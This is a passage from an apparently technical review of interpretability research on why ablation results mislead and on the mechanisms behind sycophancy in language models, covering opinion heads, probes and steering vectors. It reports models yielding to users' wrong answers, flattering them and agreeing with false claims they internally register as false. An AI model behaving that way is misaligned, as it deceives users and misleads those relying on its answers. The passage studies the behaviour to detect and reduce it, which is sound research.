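A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0 the activation no longer distinguishes the two statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one:

| Value assigned to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
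| 0 | −4 | +4 |

Setting this neuron to zero makes it signal "false" four times as strongly as the false statement normally does, rather than removing its signal. This is the wrong signal for the true statement and an exaggerated version of the correct signal for the false one. The same problem could arise with H-Neurons. If a neuron's activation rises from 5 to 6 before a wrong answer, setting it to zero on that question is a dose of −11.

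Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two "core" neurons with a large influence on the verdict in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement reduced the margin for the correct verdict by 53–57%, which the researchers treat as the core's share of the effect. But if the core carried the whole effect, the swap would reverse the verdict and reduce the margin by 200%. By the usual recovery formula for activation patching, the core's share is therefore about 26–28%, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

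They next measured how later neurons and other directions in the model's weights responded to different doses. The contribution of each one to the correct verdict, E, approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a direction's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of its connection to the core. When γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal. When γ is positive, they call it a relay. A counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 2.0 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the −1.0 and the 2.0 might think a new mechanism had switched on.

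Of 81 directions that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted a line to each direction's responses at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then tested it at −½ and +½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range, which is evidence against a sudden switch between those doses. The weights of the core and the later directions also predicted fairly well which responses would be strongest (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, perhaps because swapping one ordinary value for another does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

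This account could also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. The dose varies between prompts, so even a component with a perfectly steady response would seem to compensate erratically. Zero ablation gives a different dose on each prompt. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 overall, but its size reached 5.1 on some pairs with a small contrast. Replacing a neuron's value with one from a random prompt gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that prompt is true or false.

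There is good evidence that uncontrolled doses distort ablation results, but the experiments don't fully support the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. The main study covers one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the high proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation often goes past that point. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components might be inactive until an ablation, which their formula would not describe.

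Gong and colleagues show that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain which components respond. They found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers, but removing those sets did not reveal the backups (average AUROC 0.40). This is compatible with the dose formula, because γ depends on the pair of components. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. The known backups may therefore be more active in the intact model than their name suggests, and they already contributed 0.57 to the margin there.

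### How much opposition is there to release?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated reduced opposition from other kinds of compensation on the same name task:

harm to the margin = lost contribution − reduced suppression − net response of other components − normalisation

Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced compensation of 0.97. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 could include both true backups and steady responses of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, because the formula measures only how much each contribution changed.

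Compensation was weaker in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 to the margin, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters recovered completely. In the 12-billion-parameter version, 0.38 of the loss remained. If this holds for other tasks, ablations may be more informative in large models. But the large model still had backup heads. In a similar experiment, the remaining heads' net response was only 0.07, yet preventing selected heads from responding increased the harm by about 0.30. Changes in other heads may have cancelled most of the selected heads' compensation.

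Oskin's measurements suggest that contributions against the predicted token are large enough that a small drop in them could offset much of an ablation's effect. Across 18 models, these contributions added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in the token's favour. For example, if contributions for a token total 80 and those against it total 70, the net is 10. If removing a head that adds 2.0 also weakens the opposing contributions by 2%, or 1.4, the net falls by only 0.6. In Oskin's main model, removing the strongest supporting components lowered the logit by only 42–50% of their combined contributions.

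But most of this opposition may have little to do with the particular answer. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppress a rival token but found none. Removing eight of the components that most strongly opposed a losing token made that token win in only 8–26% of cases, and would have helped any other token just as much. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to general upkeep of the residual stream.

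Oskin also found small sets of components that were sufficient for a prediction. In the main model, a median of eight feed-forward neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output) out of 46,080 could produce the same token with all the others at that position set to zero. But the search often found a different set when it began from a random starting point, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no members in common. A small set can therefore be sufficient without being the only sufficient set or the one that contributes most to the prediction in the intact model.

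### What should replace the missing value?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input that later components need, and only this kind of damage shows what the ablated component contributed. Spoofing adds misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that no real input produces.

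Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the expected difference between the ablated and intact models' predictions

They find a* by gradient descent. Zero, the average and a value from a random input all remove just as much information about the current input. If one of them does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing. The last column below compares the methods on the name task in GPT-2 Small:

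| Replacement | Main drawback | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | May lie far outside the usual range | 11.1% |
| Average over inputs | May be a value that no input produces | 33.0% |
| Value from a random input | Carries information about the wrong input | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | Requires fitting for each task | 100% |

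So for a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how this can happen even when the component is irrelevant to the task. Every component writes to the same residual stream, so an unusual value from an irrelevant component can disrupt a relevant one later in the network.

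Optimal ablation can also miss part of what a neuron does. If the neuron's activation is 5 on every question in the test, the best constant is 5, and ablation appears to do no harm, even though the model may depend on that steady contribution. Optimal ablation measures the loss of information that varies between inputs, which is usually what a claim about hallucination concerns.

The choice of replacement value matters less for components with large contributions. When Oskin removed the components that most strongly supported a prediction, the share of predictions that changed varied by at most seven percentage points across zero, average and random-input replacements.

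Another precaution is to compare the ablation with a meaningless disturbance of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) did this in image classifiers. They calculated how ablating a block would change the residual stream, shuffled the entries of that change, and added the shuffled version to the stream instead. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled versions lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Most of the damage therefore depended on where the disturbance entered the network rather than on what the block had computed.

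The control can detect real functions. In two other image models, some ablations lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions did. The same control would be a useful addition to the H-Neuron experiments.

Kousar and Zia also found strong evidence of redundancy in a MambaVision model. Each block of a given type seemed almost dispensable on its own, but removing all of them did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations. For shuffled disturbances that were equally well aligned with each other, the ratio was at most 2.5.

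### The Donkey Kong transistor

There are reasons to be careful with ablations besides compensation and poor replacement values. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, in an early Atari console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

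Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and some were essential to just one game. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to need an operation that the other two do not. A fourth game might need it too, and some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed useless may be essential for other programs.

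The processor is deterministic and has little of the redundancy of brains, so the ablations were unusually clean. They correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did. Jonas and Kording suggest the results would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Hallucination and sycophancy are more like whole games, because a model has to parse the question, recall facts and compose a reply. A neuron might be necessary for any of these steps.

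### What null and positive results support

If ablating a component has no measurable effect on a behaviour, the model does not need that component's normal output to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs. The component may still contribute to the behaviour in the intact model, so the null result from silencing H-Neurons does not show whether they normally contribute to factual errors.

A researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs. If the behaviour now weakens, changes in those components were masking the loss. They may have taken over the ablated neurons' role, or they may have been suppressing the behaviour and then suppressed it less. Checking what they contributed before the ablation can help distinguish the two. Removing several candidates together can reveal cases where any one of them is enough to sustain the behaviour, provided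 that removing equally large control sets does less damage.

If an ablation weakens the behaviour, the model depends in some way on the component having a suitable value. The evidence that the component's information matters is stronger if the effect persists when the component's value is replaced with an average or optimal one, and if it is larger than the effect of a shuffled disturbance of the same size. Compensation by the rest of the network would then usually make the measured effect an underestimate of the component's contribution.

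Even a well-controlled positive result does not establish what the component does. Ablating attention heads that carry a user's opinion to the answer might reduce sycophancy because the model no longer has access to the opinion. The same heads might also carry the user's name, or facts needed for a correct reply. Researchers need to test whether the ablation also impairs other behaviours that depend on moving information from the prompt.

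## Is sycophancy produced by one small set of components?

The best evidence for a small set of components is for one form of sycophancy, in which the model gives in to a user who names a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few attention heads carry the user's opinion to the position where the model answers. A partly different group of heads matters when the user only expresses doubt, and flattery seems to be separate from both. The most direct claim that neurons cause sycophancy comes from a study that probably did not select neurons.

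### Tuning 3% of the units

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce sycophancy by retraining only the units that best predicted it. They used sparse autoencoders to convert activations from nine layers of Gemma-2-2B and eleven layers of Gemma-2-9B into features, and trained a probe to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses. They used the autoencoders' decoders to turn the probe's weights into a score for each unit. The top-scoring 3% or so of units accounted for 20% of the summed scores. They then trained the models to give non-sycophantic answers to prompts containing a false belief, and froze every feed-forward weight not attached to a selected unit.

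The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic response on three sets of questions, about natural language processing (NLP), philosophy and politics:

| Questions | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after | Gemma-2-9B, before | Gemma-2-9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

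Each question offers two responses, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%. The small model's fall from 90% to 50% on philosophy might mean that it stopped favouring the user's view, or that it could no longer tell the two responses apart. On politics, it started at 50% and became much more sycophantic. The larger model also became more sycophantic on politics, although the paper lists politics among the tests on which tuning reduced sycophancy. On other measures, both models mirrored the user's position less after tuning but accepted delusional statements more.

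O'Brien and colleagues did not tune a random 3% of units for comparison. Their closest equivalent to a control was a second version of their method, which chose units with a probe trained on raw activations. The two probes gave their largest weights to very different units, yet the results for Gemma-2-2B were similar, at 50% on NLP, 54% on philosophy and 86% on politics. The training itself may therefore matter more than the choice of units. Even a good control would not show that the selected units produce sycophancy, because training can make one part of a network counteract something that arises in another.

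The selected units are also probably not neurons in this report's sense. The decoder returns one score for each coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, which has the same width as the residual stream. A block normally has several times as many neurons as input coordinates, so there are too few scores to cover every neuron.

The choice of weights also suggests that the selected indices refer to coordinates rather than neurons. For each selected index i, O'Brien and colleagues unfroze column i of W_up and W_gate and row i of W_down. In the formula for the gated block given earlier, the weights of neuron i are row i of W_up and W_gate and column i of W_down. Column i of W_up instead contains the weights that every neuron in the block applies to coordinate i of the input. Tuning 3% of the coordinates would therefore slightly change every neuron in the chosen layers. Some software stores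 these matrices the other way round, in which case the unfrozen weights would belong to neuron i. But the score used to choose i would still describe coordinate i, so the score and the neuron would share an index only by coincidence.

### How a stated opinion changes the answer

Research on attention heads has been more informative, partly because researchers began by asking where in the network the user's opinion takes effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions along with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, but the models agreed more with opinions phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe".

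Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find out when the model's preference changes. This method converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's answer began to score higher than the correct one at about layer 19 of 32. They then patched activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Copying a late activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it lowered sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%.

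One patching study concludes that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. This is true but is very little help in finding where sycophancy comes from, because in Llama the study patched layer 32, the last one. By then the network has finished almost all of its computation, so patching in activations from another run mostly carries over that run's answer, and would do so for nearly any behaviour.

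Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a clever control. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied fake citations.) They prepared three versions of each question:

- In the plain version, the model correctly answers "(D)", which is the label for helium.
- In the opinion version, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The model switches to "(B)", the label for hydrogen.
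- In the label-swapped version, there is no opinion, but helium is now labelled (B) and hydrogen (D). The model again answers "(B)", this time correctly.

The answer changes from D to B in both the second and third versions, but only the second contains an opinion. A component that finds the chosen option and outputs its letter should therefore matter in both versions, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the second.

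Chen and colleagues copied activations at the last token of the plain prompt into the other two versions and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards D. In the label-swapped version, patching Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the opinion version, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

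Chen and colleagues next patched one head at a time and found two groups. Heads after layer 16 had similar effects in both versions (r = 0.85), and they call the strongest of these answer retrieval heads. Among earlier heads, effects in the two versions were only weakly related (r = 0.26), and some heads, called opinion heads, had a large effect only when there was an opinion.

| Model | Sycophantic answers left after patching opinion heads | Largest gain in accuracy from silencing one head |
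|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 18 points |

The share of sycophantic answers starts at 100% because the researchers kept only questions on which the opinion had changed a correct answer. Silencing any one opinion head lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6 points. "A few heads" fairly describes Llama, but the signal is spread more widely in the other two models.

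This is good evidence of mediation, which the H-Neuron studies lack. The plain and opinion prompts differ only in the opinion, and replacing four heads' outputs at one token position restored most of the correct answers. But counting answers can exaggerate how much of the opinion's effect passes through those heads. Suppose a model scores the correct answer 1.0 higher than the wrong one without the opinion, and 0.5 lower with it. The opinion has shifted the difference by 1.5, but removing only 0.6 of that shift, or 40%, would restore the correct answer. If every question were like this, patching would appear to eliminate sycophancy while leaving 60% of the opinion's effect in place.

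The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying the output of answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. The effect was about a fifth as large for opinion heads, as we would expect if their output means something like "the option the user named", which does little to identify the first question's answer in a different prompt.

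Mostly the same heads recur when the opinion is expressed differently. The researchers tried trivia questions without answer options, conversations in which the user proposes the wrong answer only after the model has given the correct one, and opinions that describe the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as before, and the correlations across all early heads ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. The heads therefore do more than copy a letter or word from the prompt.

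Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already present in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but the average effect of the instruction-tuned model's top ten was more than twice as large in that model as in the base model.

### When the user only expresses doubt

The overlap was much smaller when Chen and colleagues changed what the user said in the two-turn conversation from "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)" to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27.

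An overlap of four heads out of ten is still far more than chance. Llama has 544 heads in its first 17 layers, so two random sets of ten would share 0.18 heads on average. The two forms of sycophancy therefore share some early heads, but a list found with one form would miss most of the important heads for the other.

Some heads mattered only when the user expressed doubt, and several of these carried information about the model's original correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, since the user has not proposed an alternative for the heads to carry. But the evidence is indirect, because a probe shows only what a head's output contains. Chen and colleagues also found the split between the two forms in Mistral, but they could not test it in Gemma-2-9B, which gave in to simple doubt on less than 1% of questions.

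In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this form in two smaller models. They asked questions that invite common misconceptions, challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and counted how many initially correct answers became wrong. They trained probes to detect these reversals, then steered the models away from the directions the probes had found.

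| Intervention | Correct answers reversed, Gemma-3-4B | Correct answers reversed, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, feed-forward blocks | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |

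The best probe on Gemma's feed-forward activations was 97.3% accurate, yet steering with such probes worked no better than steering in a random direction. Steering the attention heads did better than the random control in both models. In Llama, however, the random direction produced 9 of the 27 points of improvement, so comparing only with the unsteered model would overstate the effect of steering with the probe.

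On a second exam benchmark, ARC, the advantage of steering Gemma's heads over the random direction shrank to about one point. In Llama, the advantage was three points on MMLU, the exam questions that Wang and colleagues used, and five on ARC.

Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended more to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology than the heads with the least accurate probes did. The attention to the apology is harder to interpret, because a head that attends to "You are absolutely right" may be detecting a reversal that has already begun. Steering that head might stop the model from following through without affecting what made it apologise.

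Gao and colleagues also tested H-Neurons with "Are you sure?" Even if that result replicated, it would not show whether H-Neurons affect how a model responds to a stated opinion.

### Do some heads register that the user is wrong?

A model that agrees with a false claim may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that the second explanation holds for 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

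Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their average output differed between prompts in which the user proposes a wrong answer and prompts in which the user proposes the right one. Pandey made a second ranking by comparing true and false statements with no user opinion, which Pandey calls the "lying" task. The top heads on the two lists overlapped by 40–87%. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance.

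Setting those 13 heads to zero raised Gemma's sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing a control set of heads with equally large output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing. So the 13 heads help to prevent sycophancy in the intact model. This fits the idea that they carry a signal that the user is wrong, but is hard to reconcile with Pandey's closing statement that they "drive agreement" with false claims.

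The effect was not consistent across models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads *lowered* sycophancy from 100% to 39%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing 57 shared heads with their average outputs had no clear effect (+3.5 points, confidence interval −10 to +17). Pandey attributes the null result to redundancy, which is reasonable given what we know about self-repair, but redundancy also means the larger model does not need these heads' normal output to be sycophantic.

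Pandey also claims that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, restoring a single head after ablating all 1,600 raised agreement with false claims from 1% to 41%. But the intact model agrees with only 1% of these claims, so restoring one head does not reproduce the model's normal behaviour. With almost all attention removed, the model can hardly compare the user's claim with the question, so its agreement may have little to do with deference.

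Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The objection depends on what each study compared:

| Study | Comparison | Heads that should stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Opinion present or absent | Those that carry the opinion, and those that output the changed answer |
| Pandey | Opinion wrong or right | Those that respond to whether the opinion is correct |
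| Genadi and colleagues | Model gave in or held firm | Those that differ between the two outcomes, including any that respond to the apology |

Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, so a head that carried right and wrong opinions in the same way would have about the same average output on both and would not be on the list. The large overlap with the "lying" task supports the objection, because that task involves no user opinion.

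The objection is correct about what the heads carry, but it does not refute the finding that silencing them changes sycophancy. The two studies could describe different stages of one process, in which some heads bring in the user's opinion and others detect that it is wrong. Both teams studied Gemma-2-9B, so comparing their lists of heads for that model would be a simple check.

Neither list is likely to cover the whole mechanism. When Pandey ablated single feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-72B, removing some of the late blocks greatly changed the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing, but only slightly changed the shared heads' signal. These blocks therefore seem to influence sycophancy mostly through routes other than the shared heads.

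The overlap between two lists of heads is also a poor indicator of how sycophantic a model is. Meta's updated training cut sycophancy from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

### Praise and matters of opinion

All the experiments on heads so far have mainly concerned factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise of the user. It uses differences in average activations to find a direction for each behaviour at every layer.

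In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered in later layers. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering was also fairly selective. Averaged over layers, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points and the rates of the other two behaviours by no more than about one point each. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

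The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is convincing, but the researchers created their examples of praise by adding compliments to existing responses. The resulting direction may therefore represent flattering words more than whatever leads a model to flatter.

The separation between true and false agreement is harder to interpret. The two differ only in whether the user's claim is correct, so a direction that separates them could reflect only the model's knowledge of the right answer. Chen and colleagues' objection to Pandey also applies here. The researchers leave open how false agreement relates to honesty more generally.

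Separate directions for agreement and praise also explain why others have managed to steer "sycophancy" as a whole. Suppose agreement corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and praise to (0, 1). Examples that mix the two equally would give an average direction of (0.5, 0.5), and adding it would increase both. A single direction can therefore steer both behaviours even if they have separate mechanisms.

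Many conversations have no correct answer to abandon. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on facts with a second behaviour, in which the model starts out neutral on a contested question and then adopts the user's opinion. The relationship between the two depended on the model:

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
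|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

The steering results followed the same pattern. In Gemma, the opinion and factual directions each changed both kinds of sycophancy by at least 63 points. In Llama, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points but factual sycophancy by only 11. Using separate directions in Llama also reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

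The Gemma result conflicts with Pandey's finding that agreement on opinions and agreement on facts had nearly perpendicular directions in every model tested, including Gemma-2-2B. The two studies used different models and recorded activations at different points. Pandey used the last token of the prompt, before the model had responded. Baez and colleagues used the end of the response, by which time a model that has given in may have written "You're right" in both cases. Similar wording could make the two behaviours look more alike than the processes that led to them are. Recording both models at both points would show how much the choice of point affects the result.

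### Does "sycophancy" name one thing inside a model?

One small set of components probably doesn't produce every behaviour called sycophancy. The different forms do share some components. For example, answer retrieval heads should be involved whenever a model settles on an answer to a factual question, whether it is yielding to a stated opinion or to simple doubt. But the model also uses these heads when it answers correctly without pressure from the user, so they cannot be what makes an answer sycophantic. The components that respond to the user's pressure are better candidates, and these differ depending on whether the user states an opinion or asks "Are you sure?"

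Different forms of sycophancy could still share a cause in training, even if no single component is responsible for them all. Training that rewards pleasing the user could strengthen several mechanisms at once, and models might then show more of every form. The term "sycophancy" would then be a useful name for that shared cause, but it would be a poor guide to which components to change.

Chen and colleagues' account, in which a small set of heads produces sycophancy, is credible for stated opinions on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Other forms of sycophancy need to be tested before the account is extended to them, and because models differ, the number of heads has to be measured in each model even for stated opinions. Two behaviours that Sharma and colleagues measured remain largely unexplored at this level: rating a text more highly because the user likes it, and repeating a user's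 mistaken attribution of a poem. None of these studies traced the components that cause them.

A useful next experiment would silence Llama's four strongest opinion heads and measure all of these behaviours in the same model. If the heads are specific to stated opinions, flattery and most reversals under "Are you sure?" should continue as before.

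## Does steering a behaviour show how the model produces it?

Steering a behaviour does not by itself show how the model produces it, because ordinary prompts may never cause the change that the experimenter makes. In the most direct test so far, steering along one direction halved a model's sycophancy, but when an instruction made the model sycophantic, that direction accounted for less than a third of the instruction's effect.

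### Building and applying a direction

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, give the formula for contrastive activation addition, a popular version of the difference-of-averages method:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

Here x_i is one of N questions, y_i⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y_i⁻ is an answer that does not, and a is the residual stream at a chosen layer when the model reads the answer. To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h at that layer with

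h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the first step in 2025 with persona vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method turns a written description of a trait into contrasting responses, filters them, and extracts a vector, usually the difference between average activations over the response tokens. The method needs only a description, so researchers can apply it to hallucination as easily as to sycophancy.

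Researchers can also use a persona vector for monitoring. They compute the activation's projection onto the vector instead of adding the vector, and a high value indicates that the trait is likely to appear.

Steering can also make a model worse at other tasks, though the drop was modest in the earlier research that Braun and colleagues cite. Too large an α can ruin the output. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B strongly towards the role of a pacifist, the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" in a loop.

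### What steering leaves out

A formula from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, helps to explain the gap between steering a behaviour and producing it. Suppose a change in the prompt moves the activation by Δ, and w measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If we copy only the part of Δ that lies along a direction d of length 1, the output changes by approximately

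(d·Δ) × (d·w)

The effect of a prompt change through a direction d depends on how far the change moves the activation along d (d·Δ) and how strongly the output responds to that movement (d·w). Steering along d with strength α changes the output by about α × (d·w), which doesn't depend on d·Δ. If d·w is 2 and d·Δ is 0, steering with an α of 3 changes the output by about 6, even though the prompt change has no effect through d.

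### Swapping one coordinate between two runs

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested both factors together, using a persona direction for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once instructing the model to be sycophantic and once instructing it not to be. Each question had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal answer. To measure the model's preference between them, they subtracted the normal answer's average log-probability per token from the sycophantic answer's.

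Next, they took the sycophantic run and changed only its coordinate along the persona direction at layer 20, giving it the value from the other run:

h_new = h⁺ + v [v·(h⁻ − h⁺)]

The vector v has length 1, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations in the sycophantic and non-sycophantic runs. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, with h⁺ = (5, 3), h⁻ = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0). Replacing the coordinate of h⁺ along v with that of h⁻ changes it by −4, so h_new = (1, 3). The opposite swap keeps the coordinate of h⁺ along v and replaces the part at right angles to v, which gives (5, 2).

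The results below are averages over 64 questions. The preferences in the middle three rows follow from the reported shares.

| Part of the layer-20 activation replaced | Preference for the sycophantic answer | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0% |
| Coordinate along the persona direction | 0.133 | 29.7% |
| Everything at right angles to it | 0.058 | 48.5% |
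| Whole activation | −0.070 | 80.8% |
| None, but with the non-sycophantic instruction | −0.146 | 100% |

Even replacing the whole activation removed only 80.8% of the effect, probably because the swap covered only the positions of the answer tokens. The instruction to be sycophantic remained in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers could still read from it.

The first two shares add up to 78.2%, not 80.8%. In general, separate shares need not add up to the joint share. In the two-number example, suppose a later layer multiplies the numbers together. The sycophantic run gives 5 × 3 = 15. Swapping the first number lowers this to 3, swapping the second lowers it to 10, and swapping both lowers it to 2. The separate reductions are 12 and 5, which add up to 17, but the joint reduction is 13. If the later layer added the numbers instead, the separate reductions would be 4 and 1, and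 the joint reduction would be their sum, 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation always add together. The small discrepancy here suggests that the later layers combined the two parts almost additively, at least on average. Swapping the coordinate after replacing the rest of the activation removes a further 32.3 points, so "about 30%" is a fair summary of the coordinate's share.

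Thirty percent is a lot for one coordinate out of thousands, so the persona direction is part of how the model carries out the instruction, but most of the effect passes through something else. Refusal looked much more concentrated, because restoring a single coordinate recovered 94.2% of the refusal signal that an ablation had removed.

The study induced sycophancy with an explicit instruction, so the direction's share might be quite different when a user's stated opinion causes it. Sycophancy of that kind depends heavily on a few attention heads in some models. The shares also measure only the model's preference between stored answers, not how sycophantic its own responses were.

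### The route that steering takes

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also traced how steering changes the model's responses. They looked for a small set of edges that could carry the effect of steering from layer 20 to the output. An edge is a connection through which one component's output enters another's input. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Judged sycophancy |
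|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Steering through the whole network | 38.7 |
| Steering only through 2,998 selected edges | 39.4 |
| Steering only through random edges | 79.7 |
| Steering through all but the selected edges | 80.0 |
| Steering through all but the random edges | 37.0 |

The selected 4.3% of available edges account for almost all of the effect of steering. From this table alone, a reader might conclude that a compact sycophancy circuit had been found.

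The results were different when the researchers looked for edges that carry the effect of the instruction itself. Removing a set of 9,776 edges lowered sycophancy from 82.0 to 20.4, so the behaviour depended on at least some of them. But when only those edges worked normally, the score was 27.4, so the set was far from sufficient. With about 100,000 edges working normally, the score was 75.1, compared with 80.5 in the intact model.

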